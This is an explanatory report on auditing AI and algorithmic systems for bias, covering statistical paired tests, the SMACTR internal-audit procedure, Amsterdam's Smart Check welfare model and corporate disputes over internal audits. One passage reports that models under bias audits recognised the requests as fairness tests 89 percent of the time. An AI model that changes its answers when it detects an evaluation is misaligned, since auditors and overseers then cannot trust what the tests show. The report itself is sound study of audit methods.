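If the model answers only yes or no, the evidence lies in the pairs where the two answers differ. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications each. The model GPT-3.5-turbo accepted the white name and rejected the Black name in 953 pairs, and did the reverse in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 points. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance. With b pairs favouring one group and c favouring the other, it calculates:

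χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

The test statistic is about 186, and chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each job posting appeared in four of them. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with postings instead of pairs as the unit, and the result held.

The 13 newer models in the study showed either no significant racial gap or one favouring Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias. But they tested only one model from before 2024, GPT-3.5, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that another version of it favoured women and minority applicants. The two teams also used different jobs and application materials. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated a paired test of venture-screening models over 13 months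 and found that results can also change over time.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference after they corrected for the number of tests. To check that the method could find a disparity, they planted artificial ones in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted difference of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but it could not reliably tell differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. In hiring, extra data let them rule out a ranking penalty as large as the 0.067 positions that an earlier study of charitable aid had reported, but they could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

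They also found that the form of the test affected the answers:

- Candidates listed first gained 0.11 rank positions, about as much as the largest effect of race.
- The models ranked applications as equal whenever only the name differed. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed.
- When the researchers asked what these requests were for, the models called them tests of bias or fairness 89 percent of the time. When the researchers hid the names among applications of varying quality, the figure was 2 percent.
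- Rewording the instructions seemed to produce a racial gap of 0.32 points, but the Black names had been attached to weaker applications. The gap shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared the same applications.

### What a name stands for

Names signal more than race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites research showing that people associate a name less strongly with a racial group if it is common among the children of highly educated mothers in that group. A distinctively Black name may therefore also suggest a poorer background. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentFairBench* that language models also infer class from names, and concluded that no name-based test can fully separate race, class and familiarity. An auditor can vary names within each race to see how much class matters, but the safest claim is that the tool responds to the name.

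An audit's results can also depend on how it signals a user's identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. They signalled the user's race by first name, dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement, and measured how each signal shifted the answers. The shifts were more similar between Black and white users signalled in the same way (average correlation about 0.98) than between users of the same race signalled in different ways (about 0.66). When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some signals favoured Black users and others favoured white users.

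A tool can also pass a paired test and still disadvantage a group. If the employer removes names before scoring, changing the name cannot change the score. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns, the impact ratios barely changed. The remaining text still predicted race and gender accurately, through details such as an applicant's past jobs or way of speaking. An auditor therefore has reason to both run the paired test and calculate impact ratios.

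### When nobody recorded race or gender

Without a record of each person's demographic group, auditors need a substitute. Gaebler and colleagues coded applicants' race and gender by watching their interview videos. This captures how applicants looked to the researchers, which may differ from how the applicants identify.

Auditors with larger files often estimate race from surname and address, a method called BISG. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compared such estimates with the race of registered voters. BISG was more likely to classify Black voters as white if they lived in richer or better-educated neighbourhoods. An auditor using it would compare a "Black" group that is poorer than the real one with a "white" group that includes some well-off Black people, and could mistake an effect of income for an effect of race. When a language model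 made the estimates, the link between neighbourhood income and misclassification was roughly half as strong for Black voters in most of the states studied, but sometimes stronger than with BISG for Hispanic voters.

American employers may soon keep less of this information. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). The reports covered employees, not applicants, so no one could calculate selection rates from them, but the commission had used them to look for signs of discrimination.

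### The danger of testing many subgroups

A tool may treat both women and Black applicants fairly on average and still treat Black women badly. Auditors therefore look at combinations of race, gender, age and disability, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a tool has no bias and an auditor runs 26 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74 percent.

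Two corrections are common when an audit runs many tests. The Bonferroni method divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 14 models, Gao and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0036 instead of 0.05, and two of the smaller racial gaps were no longer statistically significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. Neither correction fixes a test that is unreliable in small groups. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated audits of 1,000 people split into 26 groups, about 38 in each, and two of the methods tested still produced too many false alarms after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

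Comparing the best-treated and worst-treated groups creates a similar problem, because the range across six groups is usually wider than the difference between two, even if all the variation is random. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the range across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and mistook the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for evidence of substantial disparity. They later proved that chance alone produces a ratio of about 2.25.

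Strict corrections can also hide real harm to small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling a subgroup "unresolved" if it is too small for a firm conclusion, and reporting its size and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. The auditor can then collect more data, combine related groups or examine how the system makes its decisions.

### From a disparity to a cause or a breach of law

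If the hiring tool in the first example selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the auditor has measured a disparity. A paired test could show that changing a man's name to a woman's lowers the score under the test conditions. It would not show how much of the 10-point gap comes from names, or why the model responds to them. To find the reason, an auditor may need to see the training data or know what the model was built to predict, as in the hospital audit, where the problem was that the software predicted cost.

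The ratio alone does not establish whether an employer has broken the law. The federal guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016) treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory "unless justified". An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 may be able to defend it by showing that it measures skills the job requires. Another employer may have a ratio of 0.95 and still break the law if a manager deliberately marks down women. New York City's hiring-tool law requires employers to publish the ratio, but Gaebler and colleagues note that it requires nothing more of them when the ratio is low.

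## Auditing one's own system before release, stage by stage

A company's own auditors can look for the cause of a disparity before the product reaches a customer. Raji and colleagues proposed SMACTR, an internal audit procedure named for its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents for the next. Raji and colleagues expected the work to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and thought AI development needed to slow down.

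"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" illustrates the SMACTR procedure with an imaginary consultancy, Company X, which has promised transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants software that triggers a photo booth's camera when the customer smiles. Another wants a tool to screen for child abuse, similar to real ones that researchers and reporters have studied. SMACTR begins after a company has decided to audit a product, and the company can run a lighter version if it needs a less thorough assessment.

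### Scoping

During scoping, the product team gives the auditors a description of what the client wants and a statement of the principles the product should meet. The auditors hardly touch the software at this stage. They ask what it is for, whom it could affect and what has happened with similar products, including competitors'. Scoping belongs near the exploratory end of the Center for Democracy & Technology's (2025) spectrum of AI assessments, which runs from exploratory to specific. The Center notes that broad questions can uncover problems nobody foresaw.

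The auditors then write an ethical review of the planned use and a social impact assessment. For the ethical review, Raji and colleagues want a board with varied members, including independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. They also suggest asking reviewers, after a first judgment, whether they might come to regret it. The social impact assessment lists how the product could change people's health, rights or communities and rates how severe each harm would be in the planned setting.

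For the photo booth, the worst outcome at this stage seems to be a dissatisfied customer whom the camera doesn't respond to. The child-abuse tool needs a much longer review, because a bad prediction could contribute to a child's death or separate a family. The auditors also have to consider the risks of each of the many ways to build such a tool and fit it into caseworkers' decisions.

### Mapping

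After writing down the likely harms, the auditors find out who is building the product and how. They record each person's part in the project so they know whom to ask when a test goes wrong. They also write an overview of the software, which matters most when several models feed into one product, and read the files on earlier versions.

The auditors interview the developers to learn what the files leave out. One engineer may choose a dataset and another a model design, each for good reasons, and the combination may still work badly. The auditors also listen for value judgments behind the performance figures. For example, if the child-abuse team chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases, the auditors need to know who made that choice and why.

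The auditors then start listing ways the product could fail. The smile detector could exclude autistic customers, whose expressions may differ from those in the training photos, or people from cultures where they are expected not to smile in formal photographs. False alarms from the child-abuse tool could overwhelm staff and break up families that might have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.

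### Ranking the possible failures

Raji and colleagues organise this list with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard method in safety engineering. The team goes through a design part by part, asking how each could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next. As Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, teams typically rate each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiply the ratings:

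risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

A high detection score means that the team would struggle to catch the problem in advance. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Photo-booth failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses closed-mouth smiles | 4 | 6 | 7 | 168 |
| Strangers can open customers' stored photos | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
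| Shutter fires late | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |

Based on these scores, the auditors would test closed-mouth smiles first. The high detection score makes sense if the developers' test photos mostly show open grins, because the smile detector could then pass every test and still miss many customers' smiles.

The product can mislead because the ratings are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. An article in Quality Digest calls the multiplication mathematically invalid for this reason. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives a scale for clinical AI whose lowest occurrence category covers failures in fewer than 0.01 percent of cases and whose highest covers failures in more than 5 percent. Failures in the top category are therefore more than 500 times as frequent as those in the bottom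 one. If a team numbered the categories from 1 to 10, the formula would treat the difference as tenfold.

Multiplying the ratings can also give a severe harm a low score when the other ratings are low. The exposed photos score 54, well below the closed-mouth smiles, although the team rated the harm at 9 out of 10. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a car-industry handbook from the American and German bodies AIAG and VDA replaced the product with a table that looks up the three ratings together, so that a high severity still counts heavily. A company auditing the child-abuse tool could go further and test every failure that might lead to a death, however unlikely it seemed.

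The ratings also depend on who gives them. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* collected 475 high-risk failures with risk priority numbers but warned against using the numbers for analysis, because the teams had used different scales. Some teams had also argued until they agreed on a rating, while others had surveyed their members. The numbers are therefore better for ranking failures within one team's list than for comparing products.

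A team can also check its list of predicted failures against evidence from real use. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined two hospital teams' analyses of how staff used the same two antibiotics. The study compared the teams' maps of the process with observations of staff at work, showed the results to other health professionals, and compared the predicted failures with the hospital's incident reports. The photo-booth team could watch customers use a prototype and read complaints about older booths.

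In 2020 Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to ethical risks in large commercial AI products. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets out a version for AI that pairs each failure with its typical causes, warning signs and controls. It covers failures in data, models, the software tools a system uses, and the surrounding organisation, such as staff not knowing whom to tell about a problem. It also covers errors by agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks.

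### Artifact collection

An artifact is any record left by the development process, such as a design document or a description of the data. The auditors work from a checklist of records that must exist before testing can begin. Some will be scattered across teams and others will be missing. The auditors may be able to make the product team write the missing records, or they may do it themselves, but a record written months later is weaker evidence of what people knew at the time.

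The checklist includes a model card, a summary of one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed one for every released model. The card gives the model's version, intended uses, test data and known weaknesses, and breaks down its errors by group. Five of the paper's nine authors later worked on SMACTR, and the photo-booth example uses the paper's card for a smile detector.

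According to that card, the detector suits "fun applications" but not judgments about emotion, because annotators had labelled how faces looked, not what people felt. The detector was more likely to miss men's smiles than women's. Among older men whom it labelled as smiling, an unusually large share were not smiling. A photo booth triggered by smiles would therefore keep men waiting longer and photograph some older men too soon. The card also notes that Mitchell and colleagues had no data on race or skin type, so they could not test for differences by either.

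Another item is a datasheet, which describes a dataset as an electronics manufacturer describes a component. It records how the data were collected, whether there was an ethics review and what the data are suitable for. The smile detector was trained on CelebA, a public set of 202,599 celebrity photos. Raji and colleagues' datasheet lists CelebA as 58.1 percent women and 77.8 percent people aged 45 or under.

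The datasheet also lists 14.2 percent of the faces as lighter-skinned and 85.8 percent as darker-skinned, but the two figures are swapped. Its source, *Diversity in Faces* (2019), gives 85.8 percent lighter and 14.2 percent darker. A team that trusted the datasheet might add more light-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse. Because the datasheet names its source, a later auditor can find the mistake.

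If the model card for a smile detector gives the model version, the test data and the cut-off for counting a face as smiling, another auditor can repeat the test and compare the results. Without those details, the auditor has to take the developer's word. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and suggested outside audits as one of several further checks.

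Many public model cards would give a later auditor little useful information. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67 percent of models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, have a card, and that the median card is about 238 words long. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reviewed 500 cards and found that about 74 percent had no information on evaluation and nearly 68 percent had none on training data. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found dataset information for only 39 percent of models, and information on limitations and safety was mostly missing.

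Hobbyists also post on Hugging Face, so companies' internal files may be better than the model cards there. But even a detailed card can be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research showing a significant gap between the performance developers reported and what others found when they used the models.

### Testing

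The auditors now try to make the product fail, starting with the risks they ranked highest. Raji and colleagues call this adversarial testing. Here the term covers any input chosen to expose a likely failure, though in AI research it often refers to changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. For the photo booth, auditors might show the detector the same face with the mouth open and then closed. For the child-abuse tool, they would submit varied family profiles and alter details that tend to go with race or poverty, to see whether the risk score changes.

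The results go into an ethical risk analysis chart, which rates each risk as high, mid or low. The auditors base likelihood on the tests, and severity on the impact assessment and interviews. In the paper's example, the smile detector works worse for some under-represented groups, which threatens the fairness principle. Both products also put privacy at risk, since one handles images of faces and the other children's records. The auditors then update the FMEA. For instance, if the camera missed a third of closed-mouth smiles, the team could replace its guess about how often this failure occurs with the measured rate.

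Raji and colleagues do not settle how large a difference between groups is acceptable, but they suggest that AI companies could develop limits for ethical risks, much as safety engineers usually set a level of risk they will tolerate. NIST, the American standards institute, advises organisations to define acceptable limits for a system's performance and plan how to respond if the system exceeds them. Company X would do best to choose its limit during scoping. The crime laboratory that validated DNA software did not define a failing error rate, so it could call almost any result a success.

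### Reflection

Auditors and engineers compare the test results with the principles from the scoping stage and write a plan to reduce the remaining risks. For the photo booth, they might retrain the model with more photos of under-represented groups. They could also leave the smile trigger off until the customer turns it on, and explain on screen how the company stores photos. Company X could approve the booth once the team had made changes like these. The child-abuse tool is harder to fix, and the company might delay or cancel it if the team could not carry out the plan.

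The auditors then assemble an algorithmic design history file, which gathers or points to the records from every stage, and write a summary report from it. The file should let someone reconstruct the main decisions later. If customers complained about closed-mouth smiles a year after launch, an auditor could find out who listed the problem, how the team tested for it and why the company released the booth anyway. This works only if the file contains dated originals, including the early risk ratings, and not just the final version.

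Outsiders can rebuild only part of such a file. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the publicly available part of the social network's code. The researchers had no access to X's engineers or undisclosed settings, so they compiled a list of dead ends instead of the records an internal team would collect.

### What SMACTR borrows from other industries

Raji and colleagues took much of the procedure from industries that had improved their safety. Commercial airlines have about one accident per two million flights, and engineers design critical aircraft systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. The checklists and FMEA come from aerospace, as does traceability, the practice of linking each part of a design to the requirement it meets. To keep a checklist from becoming a box-ticking exercise, the paper recommends asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk rather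 than asking yes-or-no questions.

The design history file comes from medical-device makers, which American rules required to keep one in 2020. The rules also apply stricter controls to riskier uses, and place a tongue depressor in the lowest class and a deep brain implant in the highest. Intended use matters for software too. A smile detector that is harmless in a photo booth would need a much tougher audit if an employer used it to judge applicants' enthusiasm.

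The idea that internal auditors should have free access to people and records comes from finance. But when companies began automating their accounts in the 1950s, financial auditors kept using manual procedures and worked "around the computer". Critics have also faulted purely risk-based governance for failing to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis. Raji and colleagues therefore want auditors to ask open "what if?" questions as well as score known risks.

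The comparison with aircraft and medical devices fits AI less well because developers build AI differently. Safety-critical industries write down requirements before building a product, then check the product against them. AI teams change their models quickly and may never write the requirements down. A change to the data or model can also affect behaviour that nobody meant to alter. Mitchell and colleagues compared two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The first performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth treated groups more equally, so a model card for one would have misdescribed the other. A company that releases new versions often has to repeat at least the mapping, records and tests affected by each change.

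The older industries also had regulators and decades of agreed standards. An AI company that audits itself against its own principles can interpret them in its own favor. Raji and colleagues regard internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks.

### How companies do this in practice

Since companies rarely publish their internal audits, much of the evidence comes from interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI commercially. Before 2023, developers who tested for fairness often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. More recent studies describe regular tests, specialist staff and better records. But most studies rely on what employees told researchers, and few include participants from Asia, so the improvement may be smaller or less widespread than it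 looks.

American lenders have had longer to practise. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated team, and a typical audit resembled parts of SMACTR:

1. The team rates a model's risk, which is higher when the model directly affects customers.
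2. Reviewers check its inputs for protected characteristics such as race and for close substitutes. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists.
3. For the riskiest models, the team compares outcomes between groups.
4. If it finds a disparity, it looks for a fairer model that performs about as well.

Lenders differed most in the last step. Many removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few built thousands of versions and picked the fairest one that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the original. Lenders mainly tested for disparities by race and sex, although the law also covers other groups.

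**Bias tests can come too late.** Many lenders do not let the people who build a model see customers' race or sex, because they fear that using such data could itself count as discrimination, so a separate team tests the finished model. One engineer said developers were told to change a model without seeing the analysis that showed what was wrong. Some lenders now run the tests within the development team, or give developers an automatic bias estimate. One lender limits how often developers can use the estimate, so that they cannot work out customers' race by trial and error. Elsewhere, tests often come late because staff are short of time. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff had to fit their checks into product teams' deadlines and sometimes managed only superficial tests.

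Deng and colleagues found that record-keeping had improved, but teams still used different formats, disagreed about who was responsible and struggled to keep up with new versions. Some staff worried that the records had become a formality. Lenders had a practical reason to keep records, since one lawyer said that regulators expected to see a documented search for fairer models. Records are more likely to be useful if their writer expects someone to read them and ask questions.

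More than 100 of the 161 studies reported that guidance was too abstract to apply. The 22 practitioners interviewed for *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) also had trouble turning definitions of fairness into tests, and lacked time and suitable tools. Boufaied (2025) interviewed 26 people across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* and found that practices were inconsistent and fairness often gave way to other priorities. Tools alone do not solve the problem. In one study that Deng and colleagues describe, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding which ones suited their product.

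Company X could make its fairness principle testable by requiring, for example, that the camera's rate of missed smiles differ by no more than three percentage points between skin-tone groups. It would also need to specify which photos to use, how many, and what happens if the detector fails the test. The three-point limit is invented, and choosing a real one is difficult even for experienced teams. Black and colleagues found that lenders usually decided case by case how much performance to give up for a fairer model, and several interviewees wanted regulators to give them a number.

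## Whether an internal audit can stop or change a release

Suppose Company X's smile detector exceeds the three-point limit a week before the photo booths ship. The company could delay the launch, switch off the smile trigger, or decide that four points is close enough. The auditors' evidence is the same in each case, so the outcome depends on who decides and on what the company agreed before anyone saw the results.

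If the limit is already fixed, a manager who wants to launch anyway has to break a rule. Somebody must also have the power to refuse a launch, and everyone involved should know who that is. That person should sit outside the product team, since a head of product who delays a launch misses their own targets. Executives will sometimes overrule auditors for good reasons. If they have to record the auditors' advice, their own reasons for rejecting it and their names, a board or a court can later judge those reasons.

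An organisation without such rules can look for a more favourable opinion when it dislikes the first. The Dutch MP Van Oostenbruggen told the lower house of parliament that the government's own IT specialists had warned the foreign ministry that its risk score for visa applicants discriminated by nationality and sex. He said the ministry then asked a little-known Canadian firm for a second opinion. A second opinion can be sensible, but it is less convincing when an organisation seeks one only after bad news.

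### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every application for welfare and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding real errors, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together and described it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

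The team chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how its inputs produce a score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any bias in the investigators' decisions. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a second problem with these data: more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice.

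The city also had to decide what would count as bias. It settled on the false positive share:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group

Officials reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden, and that every group should carry the same amount of it. They rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because they thought it said more about the model's efficiency than about its effect on vulnerable groups. As in the COMPAS dispute, the answer depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

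| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last.

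Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the people it flagged, who faced no consequences. The model was biased against migrants and men. The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before bringing in a model, and found the opposite bias, against Dutch nationals and women.

The team tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave non-Western nationals less weight and Western nationals more, and it did the reverse among the other applicants. This weakened the link the model could learn between traits common among non-Western applicants and cases that deserved investigation. The reweighting worked on the old data, and internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more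 accurate than caseworkers. The team did not try to correct other biases, and the reweighting widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else.

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications.

| Who or what did the screening | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals; women |
| Original model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch nationals (by 30%); non-Western nationals (almost twice as likely); men (by 14%) |
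| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Western and non-Western nationals nearly equal; men still worse off |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch nationals; women (by 22%); applicants with children |

The bias had reversed. The model also sent more people for investigation than before, and was barely better than caseworkers at picking the right people. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off score that was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. The city could have raised the cut-off, but the reversal is harder to explain.

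The city's own account is more favorable to the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both the city and the journalists had an imperfect comparison because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. Privacy law also kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and gave them totals.

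"Inconclusive" may be fair as a statistical judgment. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of them. If the rate for women were 22 percent higher, it would be 12.2 percent, and the 95 percent interval for the gap would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points. These figures are invented, but they show how little a pilot of this size could establish, especially about smaller groups such as migrant women.

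Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He had required that Smart Check not discriminate unintentionally, and the team could not say with certainty that it met this requirement. The city council backed him in April 2024.

Smart Check therefore had a condition for going ahead, and a named politician outside the development team could end it. The developers had to prove they met the condition, so an inconclusive result was enough to stop them. The condition was also nearly impossible to meet, since no pilot can prove the absence of discrimination. If a numerical limit and a minimum sample had been agreed before the pilot, the team would have known what it had to show. Groot Wassink also had a political motive. He told councillors that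 he would have found a pilot with "enormous bias" very difficult to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

The public record of the decision is poor. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use but does not explain why the city gave it up. The entry still repeats claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chooses cases better than staff do.

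### Whether the city should have started

The audit can be seen as a success. The city looked for bias, found it, and withdrew the model after a few months, before it could affect the tens of thousands of people on welfare in Amsterdam. The city spent about €500,000 on staff and other costs and €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte, and it needlessly investigated some real applicants.

The city's Participation Council had wanted to stop the experiment much earlier. Its members, up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city on welfare. Staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 but failed to persuade it, even after two further meetings. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications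 were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. It also objected to using age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control.

The developers treated an objection to the whole project as a list of faults to fix. They removed age and some other variables and continued the project. Elected councillors might have taken up the broader objection, but officials told them about Smart Check only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing councillors rather than consulting them.

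Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought no amount of testing could make the idea acceptable. He argued that correcting for nationality might leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting for that might do the same to migrant women in certain postcodes. He also doubted that a city should use past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, also considers it almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely, partly because people can establish it only after it has happened. But she called it a difficult question whether governments should therefore stop using algorithms to detect fraud.

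The best argument against de Zwart is that Amsterdam went back to a process in which caseworkers review every application, and the city's own analysis found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. For that reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing system discriminated, and said the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living.

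The evidence supports both readings, because they concern different decisions. The bias tests gave the alderman good grounds to end the pilot, but they could not show whether the city should score welfare applicants at all. That question belongs in scoping, the first stage of SMACTR, and the people who raised it at that stage in Amsterdam could only advise.

Amsterdam's city government abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, soon after the project ended, saying an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. Rules published in the city's official gazette allow a new client board to advise on preparing and evaluating policy without being asked, as the old council could (Gemeenteblad, 2025).

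### Twitter's image-cropping tool

Twitter's best-known internal audit began after the software it examined had been released. The software cropped photo previews around the point where it predicted people would look first. In 2020 users posted examples in which it seemed to prefer white faces to Black ones. Twitter replied that it had tested the model for bias before launch and found none, and promised to examine it again.

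Company researchers published the second analysis as *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They joined photos of two celebrities from different demographic groups into one image and recorded which face the software cropped to. Compared with an even split, the software favoured women over men by 8 percent and white people over Black people by 4 percent. The study also identified a design flaw that amplified small differences in score. The software always cropped around the single highest-scoring point, so the preview could leave out a face that scored only slightly lower.

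The researchers recommended dropping this kind of cropping rather than adopting a model with smaller gaps, because even with equal rates, software would still determine whom a picture was about. Twitter had begun testing full-size previews in March 2021 and introduced them on its phone apps that May for photos of standard proportions. Public complaints had prompted both the audit and the product change, which overlapped, so the change cannot be attributed to the audit alone. Still, few companies have published a critical audit of their own product and then largely removed the feature.

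About 18 months later, in November 2022, Twitter dismissed nearly all of the machine-learning ethics group behind this work, including its director, Rumman Chowdhury. Elon Musk had bought the company days earlier. The dismissals show how easily an owner can end an internal audit programme that no law or contract protects, though they are not evidence that Musk was punishing the auditors, because the cuts removed about half of Twitter's staff.

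### Disputes at Google and Facebook

Two of SMACTR's creators lost their jobs at Google within about a year of publishing it. In late 2020, managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper ignored relevant research and had reached reviewers a day before its deadline. Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

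NBC News reported in 2020 that Facebook employees had studied proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. They found that users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50 percent more likely to lose their accounts than users who seemed to be white. The employees said that managers told them not to share the result or continue the research, and that Instagram launched a slightly different version without letting them test it. Facebook did not deny stopping some of the work but said the employees' method was flawed.

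A year later the Wall Street Journal published leaked research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Facebook answered that body image was one of 12 problems covered in the slides, and that on the other 11, more of the girls who struggled with a problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

Any of these replies could be right. Researchers do use weak methods, and companies are entitled to enforce their rules on confidential files. But if the Instagram study's method was flawed, the obvious next step was a better study, and the company had a conflict of interest in deciding whether to run one because the results could embarrass it. That conflict existed even if every manager acted in good faith.

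### Release reviews at AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI models now publish rules for when they will halt development or withhold a release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists conditions for halting development among their shared features. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the next level, "Critical", the framework requires safeguards during development as well.

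OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. It is therefore clear who can say no, but the advisers cannot, and the leaders who make the first decision also answer for the company's revenue. The word "sufficiently" leaves those leaders room for judgment.

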